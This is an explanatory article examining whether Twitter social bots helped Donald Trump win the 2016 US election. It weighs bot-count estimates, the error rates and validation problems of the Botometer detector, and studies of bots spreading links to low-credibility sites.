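# Social bots and Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election

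## The 2016 result and the claim about bots

On 8 November 2016 the Republican Donald Trump beat the Democrat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election. Within days, researchers and journalists argued that social bots, automated accounts that look like ordinary people, had helped him win by spreading divisive messages on Twitter (now X) during the campaign. Scholars have disagreed ever since about how much the bots affected the result, partly because people use "bot" for almost any account they distrust and "influence" for anything from a busy hashtag to a changed vote.

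### The result

The Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017) give Clinton 65,853,516 votes (48.18 per cent) and Trump 62,984,825 (46.09 per cent), a lead for Clinton of about 2.1 percentage points. But 538 electors divided among the states choose the president, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win. Nearly every state gives all of its electors to the candidate who comes first there. The state results gave Trump 306 electors and Clinton 232, but seven electors broke their pledges, which made the official count 304 to 227.

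Three states that Trump won by less than one point each made the difference.

| State | Electors | Trump | Clinton | Trump's margin | Margin as share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 16 | 2,279,543 | 2,268,839 | 10,704 | 0.22% |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 1,405,284 | 1,382,536 | 22,748 | 0.76% |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | 2,970,733 | 2,926,441 | 44,292 | 0.72% |
| Together | 46 | 6,655,560 | 6,577,816 | 77,744 | 0.56% |

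With those 46 electors Clinton would have had 278. She needed all three states, since any two of them would still have left Trump with at least 270 of the electors that the states awarded. So 77,744 votes, out of more than 136 million cast nationwide, separated the two outcomes. With a gap that small, it was reasonable to ask whether almost anything in the campaign had decided the result, and bots were a new and alarming possibility.

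### How Twitter worked, and who used it

In 2016, Twitter users posted public messages of up to 140 characters, called tweets. Users chose which accounts to follow, and tweets from those accounts appeared in their feeds. With a click or two, they could retweet someone else's post to their own followers, who could do the same. Hashtags, which are words or phrases after a # sign such as #MAGA or #ImWithHer, grouped tweets on one subject, so people could find posts from accounts they didn't follow.

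Twitter also had a list of trending topics, which, according to its help page, an algorithm chose from subjects popular at that moment and tailored to each user's location and the accounts they followed. In an older post denying that it had kept #wikileaks off the list, Twitter said the algorithm looked for topics people were discussing more than before, which were not necessarily the most discussed. A topic with a sudden burst of tweets could therefore make the list while one with heavier but steady traffic did not.

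A program can follow, retweet and post hashtags day and night, and a few hundred programs repeating one message make it look popular, but they cannot supply human readers. In April 2016 the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 accounts that he believed to be automated. *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2017) reports that the accounts had sent some 400,000 messages about Trump in a month and had retweeted his social media director nearly 15,000 times. They also urged people who had received automated phone calls from Ted Cruz, then Trump's rival for the Republican nomination, to report him to the federal regulator. Most of the accounts had no followers, and a tweet from such an account appears in nobody's feed. It can still appear under a hashtag, and a retweet from the account still adds one to the count beneath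 the original message, but the number of messages bots sent does not show how many people saw them.

Most American adults did not use Twitter in 2016. Pew Research Center's *Social Media Update 2016* (2016), based on a survey in March and April of that year, found that 24 per cent of online adults and 21 per cent of all US adults used it. Among online adults, 36 per cent of those under 30 used it, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 65 and over, who vote at higher rates. Bots' messages on Twitter could reach the other four-fifths of adults only second-hand, through friends or the press. Woolley and Guilbeault think they did have an effect through the press, because Trump's own tweeting and his supporters' automation together pushed journalists towards subjects that suited him.

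### What counts as a social bot

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and passes for an ordinary user. An openly automated account that posts earthquake alerts is not a social bot, because it doesn't pass for an ordinary user.

Researchers define social bots differently. In *The Rise of Social Bots*, Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) gave an often-repeated definition of a social bot as a program that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to imitate them and perhaps change their behaviour. Their examples include plain news feeds, which do little to imitate people. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) is stricter and uses "social" only for programs that imitate a human being, which excludes spam programs that just send out masses of messages. In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017)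 complained that existing definitions contradicted one another, and proposed one wide enough to include Apple's voice assistant Siri. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, still finds no clear definition of "bot". Studies that report different numbers of bots may therefore have counted different things.

Grimme and colleagues built a simple Twitter bot that watches for new tweets with chosen hashtags and replies to whoever posted them. It took no more than 30 lines of code, and they estimated that a moderately experienced programmer would need less than an hour to write it. Such a bot is recognisable because it replies instantly and is active around the clock. A better one pauses at night, varies its timing and posts no more than a person would. It gains followers by following strangers, many of whom follow back out of courtesy, and unfollowing those who don't.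 In 2017 neither kind held a conversation well, so Grimme and colleagues expected operators to automate the routine behaviour and leave the conversations to people.

Several other things were called bots, or confused with them, in 2016. A troll account is one that a person runs under a false identity, often for pay, and it need not involve automation. The best-known employer of such people is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, prefer the word "sockpuppet" for these accounts, and note that journalists covering the IRA wrote of Russian trolls and Russian bots as if they were the same. The distinction matters because software that detects bots by their machine-like behaviour may well miss a paid employee typing posts by hand.

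A paid advertisement reaches people because somebody has bought the space, so it needs neither followers nor retweets. The buyer may be a campaign or someone concealing their identity. Facebook and Twitter told Congress that the IRA had bought advertisements aimed at American voters. An untrustworthy website, often called a fake news site, is one that researchers list as regularly publishing false or dubious political stories. It doesn't need Twitter to publish them. A single invented story can pass through every channel. A site makes it up and buys an advertisement for it, bots retweet the link, a troll account defends it in the replies, and people who believe it send it to their relatives. Even then, researchers have to measure visits to the site and bot activity separately, because neither can be inferred from the other.

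Partly automated human accounts, or "cyborgs", are the hardest to classify under the definition of a social bot. *Inside Trump's 'cyborg' Twitter army* (2016), a notice from DemTech, the Oxford research group that studied bots in the campaign, describes these accounts as mixing automated activity with human input and lists them among Trump's assets.

Suppose a real Trump supporter, tweeting under his own name, installs a program that retweets every post from the campaign. Software then partly runs the account, and his followers cannot tell that he did not choose each retweet himself. By the definition above, his account is a social bot, even though he is a real person who means every word, because "bot" describes how the messages are sent. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that some users volunteered their real profiles for this kind of automation during the 2017 British general election.

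Gorwa and Guilbeault say that nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a bot, and they ask whether a person who merely schedules tweets in advance should count. A workable test is whether the program chooses what to post. Someone who writes ten tweets and has software release them through the day is still an ordinary user by this test, but a supporter whose software retweets automatically has let the program choose.

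CBS News' *Crackdown On 'Bots' Sweeps Up People Who Tweet Often*, an Associated Press story from the summer of 2018, describes Nina Tomasieski, a 70-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who spent up to 14 hours a day tweeting for Trump and his allies. She had some 51,000 followers and belonged to about ten private groups of 50 members each, in which everyone retweeted everyone else. Twitter's screening repeatedly flagged her and her friends. "Almost all of us are considered a bot," she said. On the facts in the story, she was a person wrongly labelled a bot.

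From outside, Tomasieski's account looks much like an automated supporter's. In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) treated an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with election hashtags, though they conceded that extremely active people might reach that pace. Tomasieski took care to stay under roughly 100 tweets an hour, so on a busy day she could have reached their threshold in a little over half an hour. Government Executive (2016) had the same problem midway through the campaign. Some accounts that scored high as likely bots seemed to be run by people, and some were just supporters who retweeted incessantly.

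A supporter who used a program to retweet posts would presumably have retweeted some of them by hand without it, so only the extra retweets can be attributed to the bot.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Bots helped Trump win" can mean three things, and writers have often moved from one to another without noticing.

The mildest version of the claim is that bots distorted the online discussion by producing a large share of the election tweets and making some messages look more popular than they were. Chaffee (2016) described bots as "swaying the discourse" in *Real or not?*, the University of Southern California's election-day announcement of a study by its own scientists. Researchers can test this claim using Twitter data, without studying voters.

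A stronger claim is that bots influenced some voters. Woolley and Guilbeault, who spent nine months among campaign staff and bot makers, call the supposed mechanism "manufacturing consensus". Bots follow, like and retweet a candidate, which makes him look popular and leads real people to support him. They present this as a theory of what bots can do. One of their informants, a Republican National Committee employee they call Jane, said that campaigns at every level used bots and that the money was wasted, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes".

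Woolley and Guilbeault call it a straw man to dismiss bots because nobody can trace a vote directly to a tweet. They say the better question is whether bots can affect the flow of political information, which may in turn influence voting. This is a fair defence of studying bots, but it doesn't adequately answer Jane, who doubted that any such effect reached the vote. Woolley and Guilbeault also report that strategists who used bots often did not know whether they had changed what anyone read.

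The strongest claim is that bots decided the election, meaning that Clinton would have won without them, all else being equal. Four days after the vote, Wired ran a story whose title, repeated in DemTech's *How Bots, Twitter, and Hackers Pushed Trump to the Finish Line* (2016), comes close to making this claim. The story opens with the statement that automated pro-Trump accounts sent seven times as many messages as pro-Clinton ones after the third debate. This is evidence for the mildest claim, although the headline suggests the strongest. The figure most often quoted in support of the strongest claim, 3.23 percentage points of the vote, comes from a 2018 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

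### What the strongest claim needs

For bots to have decided the election, five things must all be true.

1. There were many bots. This depends on telling them apart from people like Tomasieski.
2. They spread divisive or false content. In principle a bot could win votes with accurate and civil messages, but the accusation concerns the other sort.
3. Voters saw it. The word for this is exposure: a message appears before a person, whether or not they read or believe it. Other bots do not count, and neither do readers who cannot vote in American elections.
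4. It changed votes or turnout. A committed Trump voter who scrolls past fifty pro-Trump tweets and then votes for Trump has changed nothing, unless he would otherwise have stayed at home.
5. The net change was large enough in the deciding states. "Net" is there because some bots worked for Clinton, and because a message can put people off. The change had to exceed 10,704 votes in Michigan, 22,748 in Wisconsin and 44,292 in Pennsylvania, all three at once. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two, while a voter who stays at home moves it by one. Any number of persuaded Californians would have made no difference.

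The mildest claim needs little more than the first two premises, and the claim about some voters needs the first four. Evidence is harder to collect for the later premises. Anyone with access to Twitter's data can count tweets, but to learn what a person saw, researchers need that person's cooperation or browsing records, and no one can rerun the election without the bots to see how the result would have changed. Good evidence for the early premises cannot make up for missing evidence for the later ones, so the following sections examine the premises in order, starting with how many bots there were.

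## How many bots there were, and how researchers identified them

Bessi and Ferrara (2016) estimated that about 400,000 social bots took part in the election discussion on Twitter, making up nearly 15 per cent of the accounts involved. They attributed 3.8 million tweets to these bots, or 19 per cent of the total. Their paper, *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, appeared in the online journal *First Monday* on 7 November 2016, the day before the vote, and researchers still quote its figures.

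### From 7,183 accounts to 400,000

Bessi and Ferrara queried Twitter's search service every ten seconds for tweets containing any of 23 election hashtags and phrases. In three periods between 16 September and 21 October, with breaks for maintenance, they collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts. To find the bots, they used BotOrNot (later renamed Botometer), a free Indiana University program that Ferrara helped make. It scores accounts from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble known bots, and Bessi and Ferrara counted any account above 0.5 as a bot.

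Twitter restricted how much account data anyone could request, so the researchers scored only the 50,000 accounts, out of 2.8 million, that had tweeted most about the election. These made up about 2 per cent of the accounts but had written 12.6 million tweets, around 60 per cent of the total. BotOrNot scored 7,183 of them above 0.5, the cut-off for bots, and these had written 2.33 million tweets. The researchers could not classify another 2,654 because the score was too close to the cut-off or the account had disappeared.

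The headline figures of about 400,000 bots and 3.8 million bot tweets are extrapolated from the busiest 50,000 accounts. The 7,183 bots found there were 14.4 per cent of those accounts, and 14.4 per cent of all 2.78 million accounts is just under 400,000. Those bots posted 2.33 million of the group's 12.6 million tweets, or 18.5 per cent, and 18.5 per cent of all 20.7 million tweets is 3.8 million. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the 2.7 million accounts nobody scored contained the same proportion of bots as the busiest 50,000.

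That assumption is doubtful. The unscored accounts had written about 8 million tweets, or three each in five weeks, and few people would build a propaganda bot to tweet so rarely. Bessi and Ferrara list incessant activity among the strongest signs of a bot. In *#DebateNight*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) warned that choosing the most active accounts could inflate the estimate, because activity is one of the things BotOrNot measures.

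Without the extrapolation, the study found 7,183 likely bots, which made up 0.26 per cent of the 2.8 million accounts and wrote 11 per cent of the tweets. With the extrapolation, the bots' share of the tweets rises only moderately, to 19 per cent, while their share of the accounts grows more than fiftyfold.

### How Botometer scores an account

*BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) described the program as it stood in the year of the election. A user entered the name of an account, and the program retrieved that account's recent tweets and tweets mentioning it from Twitter. It then turned this data into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some features described the profile, such as its language and creation date. Others described the timing of the account's tweets, the people it was connected to, the network of retweets and mentions around it, and the grammar and emotional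 tone of its tweets.

Davis and colleagues gave the program about 15,000 accounts labeled "bot" and 16,000 labeled "human". A standard algorithm called a random forest then found which features separated the two groups, so nobody had to write a rule about how many tweets a day make a bot. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions (was the account created after a certain date? does it tweet more than a certain number of times a day?) that ends in a verdict. A new account goes through every tree, and its score is the fraction of trees that end in "bot".

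A score of 0.6 means that 60 per cent of the trees voted "bot", not that the account has a 60 per cent chance of being one. In *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), who include several of the tool's makers, report that users very often confused the two. Later versions therefore show a scale from 0 to 5.

The program only gives a score, so anyone who wants to count bots has to choose a cut-off. Published studies have used 0.43, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.76. The program's makers advised on their website against using a cut-off to separate bots from humans, but a headline that gives a percentage of bots depends on one.

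Bessi and Ferrara wrote that BotOrNot had an accuracy above 95 per cent, but the 0.95 that Davis and colleagues published was a different measure, the "area under the curve", or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human from the labelled accounts, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on any cut-off, and it does not show how many humans score above 0.5. Davis and colleagues also cautioned that 0.95 was probably too high, because the labelled accounts were old. When Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, tried the program on a newer and harder set of accounts, the AUC fell to 0.85, then recovered to 0.94 once they had added the new accounts to the training data.

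### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Suppose that 10,000 accounts discuss an election and that 200 of them, or 2 per cent, are bots. A detector that catches 90 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans would flag 180 of the bots and 490 of the 9,800 humans. Only 27 per cent of the 670 flagged accounts would be bots.

A bot detector's flags are more reliable when bots make up a larger share of accounts, a share statisticians call the base rate. A detector might catch 90 per cent of bots but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of human accounts. If 200 of 10,000 accounts are bots, it will flag 670 accounts, of which only 180 are bots. A researcher who simply counts the flagged accounts will report that 6.7 per cent are bots, more than three times the true figure. If there are no bots, the detector will still flag 500 accounts. If there are 1,500 bots, it will flag 1,775 accounts,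 and 1,350 of those, or 76 per cent, will be bots.

Researchers can correct for this. If a detector flags a share *q* of all accounts, catches a share *t* of the bots and wrongly flags a share *f* of the humans, the true share of bots is (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the example, that is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. But a small change in *f* changes the result a lot. With the same 670 accounts flagged, the true share of bots would be 3.1 per cent if the detector wrongly flagged 4 per cent of humans, and 0.8 per cent if it wrongly flagged 6 per cent.

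BotOrNot classified 7,183 of Bessi and Ferrara's 50,000 accounts as bots, so *q* was 14.4 per cent. Nobody knows the false-positive rate, *f*, for people who tweeted about the 2016 election all day. If it was as high as 14 per cent, false positives could account for nearly all of the accounts classified as bots. Bessi and Ferrara looked through the few hundred accounts with the highest scores and found no recognisable organisations among them. This check was useful because earlier versions of BotOrNot had often mistaken news agencies and party offices for bots, but it doesn't show how many of the 7,183 were people like Nina Tomasieski.

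Since its third version, Botometer has also offered a "complete automation probability", which assumes that 15 per cent of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that this figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and that nobody had checked the accounts behind it by hand. They call the procedure circular, because a classifier needs an estimate of how common bots are to sort accounts well, and researchers then use its results to estimate how common bots are. Moving the cut-off has the same effect as changing the assumed share of bots, so a researcher who expects many bots can choose a low cut-off and find many.

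### What happened when people checked

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, and later Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts they could identify for themselves as bots or humans.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on easy cases. The humans were members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and the bots were mostly accounts that openly identified themselves as bots. They added a set of accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled, and collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. They then resampled the data so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots, and applied a cut-off of 0.76, much stricter than Bessi and Ferrara's. Even so, 41 per cent of the flagged accounts belonged to humans, and the tool missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When German politicians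 were the only humans in the sample, those figures rose to 76 per cent and about 90 per cent.

The 15 per cent figure was the top of the range that Botometer's makers had estimated for Twitter as a whole. If only 2 per cent of accounts are really bots, then at the error rates in the full mixture, only about one in seven flagged accounts would be a bot.

The scores also changed. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the openly declared bots scored both above and below the 0.76 threshold, so a study could have counted them as bots or not depending on the day.

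The German results may have little bearing on an American election, since Botometer worked better in English. It distinguished members of Congress from bots well, with an AUC of 0.93. But when Gallwitz and Kreil had run the members of Congress through Botometer a year earlier, in April 2018, it had classified 47 per cent of them as bots at the usual cut-off of 0.5. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 per cent. They suspect that Botometer's makers had meanwhile added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the good result for Congress in 2019 mainly shows that Botometer was tested on accounts it had been trained on. In May 2019 it still classified 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 18 per cent of Reuters journalists as bots, and 36 per cent of the known bots on a list from the magazine *New Scientist* as human.

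Gallwitz and Kreil then checked by hand the accounts that Botometer-based studies count as bots. They started with a study that found that 9.9 per cent of the followers of German political parties were social bots at the time of the 2017 election. The researchers behind it could not supply a credible example, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in 2019 with the same cut-off score of 0.76. This time the procedure classified 51.8 per cent of the followers, more than 270,000 accounts, as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil examined every 2,500th of these accounts, 109 in all, by reading the tweets and checking their timing and the software that had sent them. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted exactly once, and a new account with a single tweet reliably got a score close to the maximum. Others had been silent for years, or had let a mobile game post their progress.

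Gallwitz and Kreil got their other list from researchers who had studied tweets about vaccines and, unusually, agreed to share it. It labelled 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts as bots. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. These included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, for purposes such as advertising research jobs, and none spread anti-vaccine propaganda.

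Gallwitz and Kreil conclude from this that research based on Botometer has studied nothing but false positives, and that nobody has yet produced one credible example of a malicious social bot. The evidence doesn't support such broad claims. If 2 per cent of the 270,000 flagged followers were bots, there would be more than 5,000 of them, yet a sample of 109 would have about a one in nine chance of containing none. Eleven of the vaccine accounts had been deleted before anyone could check them, and some of these may have been bots that Twitter removed. There are also documented cases of malicious bots. The data sets that researchers use to train detectors include fake accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014, and a group of automated accounts that one person ran to amplify the American right. Patrick Ruffini's list appears to be another case.

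Their narrower finding, that almost everyone the tool had labeled a bot on both lists was a person, is hard to dispute, though. Neither list came from the 2016 election. Doing the same check on the accounts Bessi and Ferrara studied would require the account names, and they published only about a dozen examples, far too few to estimate an error rate.

### What the tool learned from

Part of the problem lies in the labelled accounts that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 collections of these accounts. A single decision tree of at most four successive questions came within ten percentage points of the best accuracy published for more elaborate classifiers on nearly all the collections, and within five on most.

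These results made bots seem too easy to recognise, so Hays and colleagues examined the questions used in the decision trees. In one widely used collection, a single question about the wording of the tweets classified 98 per cent of the accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". In another collection, the classification depended almost entirely on whether Twitter had verified the account.

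Davis and colleagues trained BotOrNot on one of the 11 collections, which consists largely of spam accounts that another team trapped over some eight months from December 2009. Very few of the spam accounts were created more than a month before the trapping began, so an account's age predicted its label well, and a program trained on the collection may well learn to label new accounts as bots. Bessi and Ferrara name recent creation as one of the strongest signals of a bot, but an ordinary voter who joined Twitter to follow the 2016 campaign would also have had a new account. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the team that trapped the spam accounts called them "content polluters" and did not claim that they were automated.

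Hays and colleagues then trained a random forest on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans it identified correctly, which is 50 per cent for pure guessing. In six of ten tests the score was between 52 and 57 per cent. The three good scores, from 77 to 84 per cent, came from collections that shared accounts or methods with the others. The test is somewhat unfair to Botometer, because the forest used only a few profile counts, such as followers and tweets, while Botometer uses more than 1,000 features. But Yang and colleagues also found in a similar experiment that a program trained on one collection often did badly on another.

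People supplied most of the labels, so the labels may reflect their biases. Hays and colleagues cite research in which human judges were more inclined to call an account a bot when they disagreed with its opinions. In an election study, labelers could therefore mistake political opponents for bots.

### The tool-makers' answers

Botometer's makers have conceded some of this criticism, but argued that several of the German politicians the tool flagged may have used some automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked all 27 and found automation in only one case, a politician whose Facebook posts were automatically shared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. In 2020 the makers released a fourth version, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree performs better, though they think its training data are still inadequate for languages other than English. They recommend using the tool as one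 step in a process in which researchers check a good sample of accounts by hand.

Yang and colleagues accept that accuracy falls on accounts unlike those in the training data, and that collecting enough new examples is extremely expensive because new kinds of bot keep appearing. They see more promise in searching for groups of accounts that behave alike, since accounts that look normal individually can look suspicious as a group. This method would catch networks of bots, but also networks of volunteers like Tomasieski's private groups, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated accounts are not always automated.

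Outsiders can no longer repeat most of these tests because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Many research projects stopped. Some research has moved to other sites. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026), for example, covers the discussion site Reddit. Researchers also still build Twitter detectors, such as BotUmc (2025), which is designed to account for uncertainty in its classifications.

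Bots that use language models to write their posts are harder to detect. Varol and colleagues found that tweet content and profile data were the most useful evidence for detecting simple bots, but a language model can write tweets that read like a person's. A program trained on spam from 2010 has no examples of such accounts, and the results of Hays and colleagues give little reason to expect that it would recognise them. This does not affect the 2016 count, because bots then were poor at conversation.

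### Counting posts instead

Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, the Oxford group, classed an account as "highly automated" if it averaged at least 50 election tweets a day. That meant at least 200 over the four days around a debate, or 450 over the nine days from 1 to 9 November. Anyone can apply this rule, which needs no classifier or training data. The group published a memo on each of the three presidential debates and one on the election.

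| | First debate | Second debate | Third debate | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (2016) | 26–29 Sept | 9–12 Oct | 19–22 Oct | 1–9 Nov |
| Pro-Trump tweets for each pro-Clinton tweet, highly automated accounts only | 4.4 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Highly automated accounts' share of all tweets in the sample | 23.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 17.9% |

Very few accounts produced all this. Kollanyi and colleagues counted 4,160 among the 3.7 million users in the election sample. The 20 busiest averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, close to one a minute around the clock, which no single person keeps up by hand. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Third U.S. Presidential Debate* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) reports 6,520 such accounts among 1.6 million users.

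The seven-to-one figure that Wired repeated comes from the third debate. Automated accounts leaned further towards Trump than ordinary accounts did, but much of the imbalance had nothing to do with automation. In the same sample, 46.7 per cent of all tweets carried only pro-Trump hashtags and 10.4 per cent only pro-Clinton ones, and accounts that tweeted fewer than 50 times a day favoured Trump by 3.8 to one. At the election, ordinary accounts favoured him by 2.6 to one and highly automated ones by 4.9 to one. For the first debate, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the First U.S. Presidential Debate*, estimated that automated accounts produced about a third of the pro-Trump traffic and a fifth of the pro-Clinton traffic.

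The memo on the election describes the gap as widening from four to one at the first debate to five to one by election day. But the four ratios dip slightly, jump at the third debate and then fall back, so they don't show a steady trend. The samples also differ in length and use different sets of 47 to 72 hashtags. Because #Trump counted as pro-Trump and #HillaryClinton as pro-Clinton, a tweet that used one of these hashtags to attack the candidate could be counted as support.

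Studies that used BotOrNot also found that bots leaned Republican, but less strongly. Bessi and Ferrara identified 2,457 bots that clearly took a side, of which 76 per cent supported Trump, compared with 70 per cent of the humans who took a side. Rizoiu and colleagues studied 17,561 likely bots around the first debate, but only 435 took a side through their hashtags, with 250 supporting the Republicans and 185 the Democrats.

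The 50-a-day rule flags people like Tomasieski and would probably miss much of Ruffini's list, whose accounts averaged only about 27 messages a day each.

### Fifteen per cent or 0.2 per cent

The working paper behind the 3.23-point figure classified 1,754 of about 873,000 accounts as bots in the same election, or 0.2 per cent, using its own rule about how accounts post. Bessi and Ferrara's share of accounts is about seventy times as large.

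| Who counted | Accounts | Method | Bots or highly automated accounts | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | 2.8 million | BotOrNot above 0.5, on the busiest 50,000, then extrapolated | about 400,000 | nearly 15% |
| Woolley and Guilbeault | 1.8 million | BotOrNot above 0.5, on a random sample of 157,504 | – | over 10% |
| Rizoiu and colleagues | 1.45 million | BotOrNot above 0.6, on every account | 17,561 | 1.2% |
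| Kollanyi and colleagues, third debate | 1.6 million | at least 50 tweets a day | 6,520 | 0.4% |
| NBER working paper | 873,000 | own rule about posting | 1,754 | 0.2% |
| Kollanyi and colleagues, election | 3.7 million | at least 50 tweets a day | 4,160 | 0.1% |

The methods define a bot differently. The Oxford and NBER rules count an account as a bot only if it did something unusual during the campaign. BotOrNot classifies accounts by how closely they resemble bots, so it can label an account a bot even if it has tweeted only three times.

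The choice of sample also matters. The 7,183 accounts that Bessi and Ferrara actually flagged are 0.26 per cent of their total, very close to the NBER figure, so their extrapolation appears to explain almost the whole gap between the two estimates. But Woolley and Guilbeault applied the same cut-off to a random sample, without extrapolating from the busiest accounts, and still got more than 10 per cent. Bessi and Ferrara may therefore have estimated fairly well how BotOrNot would have classified the other 2.7 million accounts. Those classifications could still have been wrong, though. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave high scores to real people among the German followers who had hardly ever tweeted, and a random sample of Twitter users includes many people like that.

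The cut-off also has a large effect. Rizoiu and colleagues examined 100 accounts with scores above 0.5, found several humans among them and raised the cut-off to 0.6. This classified 1.2 per cent of the accounts in their dataset as bots. They treated the 34 per cent that scored 0.2 or less as human and left the roughly 60 per cent in between unlabelled. The cut-off may not explain all of the difference from Woolley and Guilbeault's figure, because they collected tweets over only two hours and some accounts had disappeared before they fetched the scores in July 2017.

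None of these figures measures how many bots there were. The 15 per cent estimate is almost certainly too high, because it relies on a detector that mistakes many people for bots and on extrapolation to accounts that barely tweeted. The 0.2 per cent estimate could be too low, because a rule based on unusual posting misses bots that post at a human pace. The evidence fits thousands of heavily automated accounts, perhaps tens of thousands, much better than hundreds of thousands. Thousands were enough to produce many tweets. In the Oxford election sample, the 4,160 accounts classed as heavily automated were about one user in 900 but wrote 18 per cent of the messages.

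## Whether bots spread divisive and false content

The accusation is that bots spread false and divisive material further than people alone would have. Researchers call this amplification, which means making a message reach more people, or look more popular, than it otherwise would. A few thousand accounts could write a fifth of the election tweets and still do little harm if the tweets were accurate and uncontroversial, or if nobody passed them on.

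### How a bot can amplify a message

The simplest way for a bot to spread content is to post a link that real users then retweet. An account can do this with few or no followers. In data on the first 2016 debate, Rizoiu and colleagues found an account with no followers that started a chain of 58 tweets, and another with two followers whose only tweet in the data got 18 retweets. Such cases are rare. Of the users who posted an original tweet during that debate, 72 per cent got no retweets.

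A bot can also retweet someone else's message just after it appears, when its retweet count is still near zero. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes how this false popularity deceives both people and ranking algorithms, since both take a high count as a sign of interest. Bought followers also create false popularity, and thousands of them cost only a few dollars.

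When a bot replies to a prominent user, normally only that user and people who follow both accounts will see the reply in their feeds. But if a politician with millions of followers retweets a link from the reply, the link can reach those followers too.

Finally, a group of bots can post the same hashtag at the same time. Twitter's trending list favored hashtags whose use rose suddenly, so a few hundred accounts acting together had a fair chance of getting one onto it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Scrutiny Over Fake Accounts Turns From Facebook To Twitter* (2017), Twitter told congressional investigators that bots had tried to influence the trending lists in this way.

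### Links to low-credibility sites

The most detailed evidence that bots amplified false stories comes from the Indiana University group that built Botometer. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) judged articles by their source, because there were too many to check individually. They took 120 websites that news and fact-checking organisations had listed as regular publishers of false or misleading material, and used a program called Hoaxy to collect every article on those sites and every public tweet that linked to one. Between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, they gathered 389,569 articles and 13.6 million tweets. For comparison, they collected 15,053 articles from fact-checking sites and 1.1 million tweets linking to those.

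One of the articles, published four days before the vote and shared in more than 30,000 tweets, claimed that Clinton's campaign chairman practised an occult ritual. Others were less clearly false, because the list of sites included the satirical newspaper The Onion and partisan outlets of the right and left such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats. To see how much of the material was false, the researchers checked two samples of 50 articles and could verify fewer than 15 per cent, counting satire as misinformation. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with only the 65 sites that appeared on at least three lists.

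The researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 accounts from all those that had posted at least one of the links. An earlier version of the paper, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), gives the counts. Botometer could score 915 of the accounts and put 54 of them, or 6 per cent, above 0.5. Those 54 had posted 3,587 (31 per cent) of the sample's 11,656 tweets linking to low-credibility articles, but only four of its 598 tweets linking to fact-checks. Among the accounts that had shared the most low-credibility links, the researchers classified 33 per cent as likely bots, over five times the proportion in the random sample.

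The 31 per cent figure, often quoted as the bots' share of fake news on Twitter, is based on only 54 accounts. They averaged 66 links each, compared with about nine for the rest of the sample. Some accounts in the full data posted a single article hundreds or thousands of times, so adding or removing one such account from the sample could have changed the figure by several percentage points.

If Botometer wrongly flagged 5 per cent of humans, it would have flagged about 46 of the 915 accounts even if none were bots. Shao and colleagues checked whether Botometer simply gave high scores to busy accounts by comparing scores with activity in 11,190 other accounts, and found no correlation. That makes it less likely that the 54 flagged accounts were ordinary heavy users, but it doesn't exclude devoted partisans like Nina Tomasieski. Even among the most active sharers, two-thirds of the accounts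 scored as human.

Nearly half of the study period fell after the election, and the researchers did not add 49 of the 120 sites, including Breitbart, until December 2016. The study therefore mostly describes how such links spread around the election and only partly covers the campaign.

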